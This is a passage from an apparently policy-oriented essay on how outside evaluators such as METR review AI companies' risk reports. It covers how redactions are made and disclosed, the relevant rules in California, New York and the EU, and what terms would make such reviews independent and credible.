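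After the GPT-5 report came out, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and specific language about its checklist of assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had not affected the conclusions or the tone. The list is short and harmless, and it would have been more useful in the report itself, because most of the report's readers will never see the comment.

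In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR used confidential information without publishing it. To forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become, METR had to guess how long before release OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally. Before OpenAI had shared any information on the subject, METR assumed 60 days. OpenAI then provided confidential information, and METR told readers that, in light of it, the cautious upper limit in its forecast was justified. Because METR had picked its assumption first, readers know it didn't work backwards from the confidential information. Larkmoor's institute could likewise write down, before it opens the annex, which scores would make it reject the conclusion.

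The Frontier Risk Report came closer to independence. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies that had given it access. Each company then approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. METR wrote that report from what was left and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

The companies did have other kinds of influence, which METR describes candidly. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out some interesting supporting detail without saying where. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It also sometimes dropped an unflattering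 claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The statement at the top of the report, that no further redacted information was important except where noted, therefore reflects METR's judgement of importance and doesn't mean that little was missing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) has the heaviest redactions in the table but also explains them best. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and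 could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The reviews that gave the company the broadest powers have the fewest redactions, which can be explained by what the reviewers had seen. For the October misalignment review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The acceleration assessment drew on extensive private data, so there was much more to remove. "No redactions" may therefore mean only that the reviewer didn't learn any secrets. A statement about an outside check should cover what the reviewer saw as well as what the company cut.

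### What the rules require

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it must publish only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

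The law requires large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't require a developer to tell readers whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material, or to show that material to an outside reviewer. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban might apply if a redaction left a public conclusion much more reassuring than the private one.

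Anthropic follows its own policy when it explains redactions in its risk reports. The company wrote in February that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so the risk reports are a poor guide to compliance with that law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it takes a similar approach to redaction. A developer that writes a careful statement for California should have to change little in it for New York.

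Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office their full report on a model's safety, with redactions only where national security laws require them. They publish a summarised version if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove from it whatever would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They must keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

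The Code does not call for a label on each removal, so European readers may learn less than Californian readers about what is missing. But under the Code a public authority gets nearly the whole text, which California's law does not guarantee. Larkmoor's statement and its arrangement with the institute combine the two approaches.

Outside evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The evaluators know from experience what goes wrong, but they are writing rules for themselves, and companies remain free to offer worse terms.

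### How far readers can trust a reviewer

The case for outside review rests on its results. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its account of the training pressure, and METR publicly corrected the survey result. Even when Anthropic could veto publication, METR wrote that the evidence in the February 2026 report was not enough to establish its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds.

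The argument against this kind of review is that readers see only the reviews that companies allowed. If a company vetoed a damaging review and the reviewer had promised confidentiality, nobody outside would know. A company also doesn't need a veto, since it can decline to invite a critical reviewer back. A reader's comment under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report made this point, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

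Access is a bigger problem than money. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and free model usage. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An organisation with that much funding can manage without a company's goodwill but not without its access, because donors can't supply unreleased models or unredacted reports.

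It would help if someone other than the company's managers chose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can request an external review of the risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

The full text can also leak from a reviewer, as METR's exposed database showed. That is a reason to share the annex with one well-protected institute instead of five, and to ask before sending the file how the institute will store it.

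Larkmoor can fix part of the trust problem through the terms it offers, and the most useful term is to announce the review before it starts. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the review of the Opus 4.6 report, that the review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that the review never appeared. Like a published hash, an announcement leaves a public record that someone can later ask about.

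Larkmoor should also give up any veto and let the institute publish on its own website by a date agreed in advance. Larkmoor can keep the right to remove hazardous details, names and trade secrets, as long as the institute may state how many passages Larkmoor removed, why, and whether its findings depend on them. The institute should also be free to say when it disagreed with a removal. A reviewer that has to save its objections for the worst cases, as METR did, will let many smaller problems pass, and this right would let it record those too without having to contest each one.

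If no qualified reviewer will accept the job in time, Larkmoor should say in the statement that nobody outside the company has seen the withheld evidence. It should then weaken the conclusion to what the published evidence supports.
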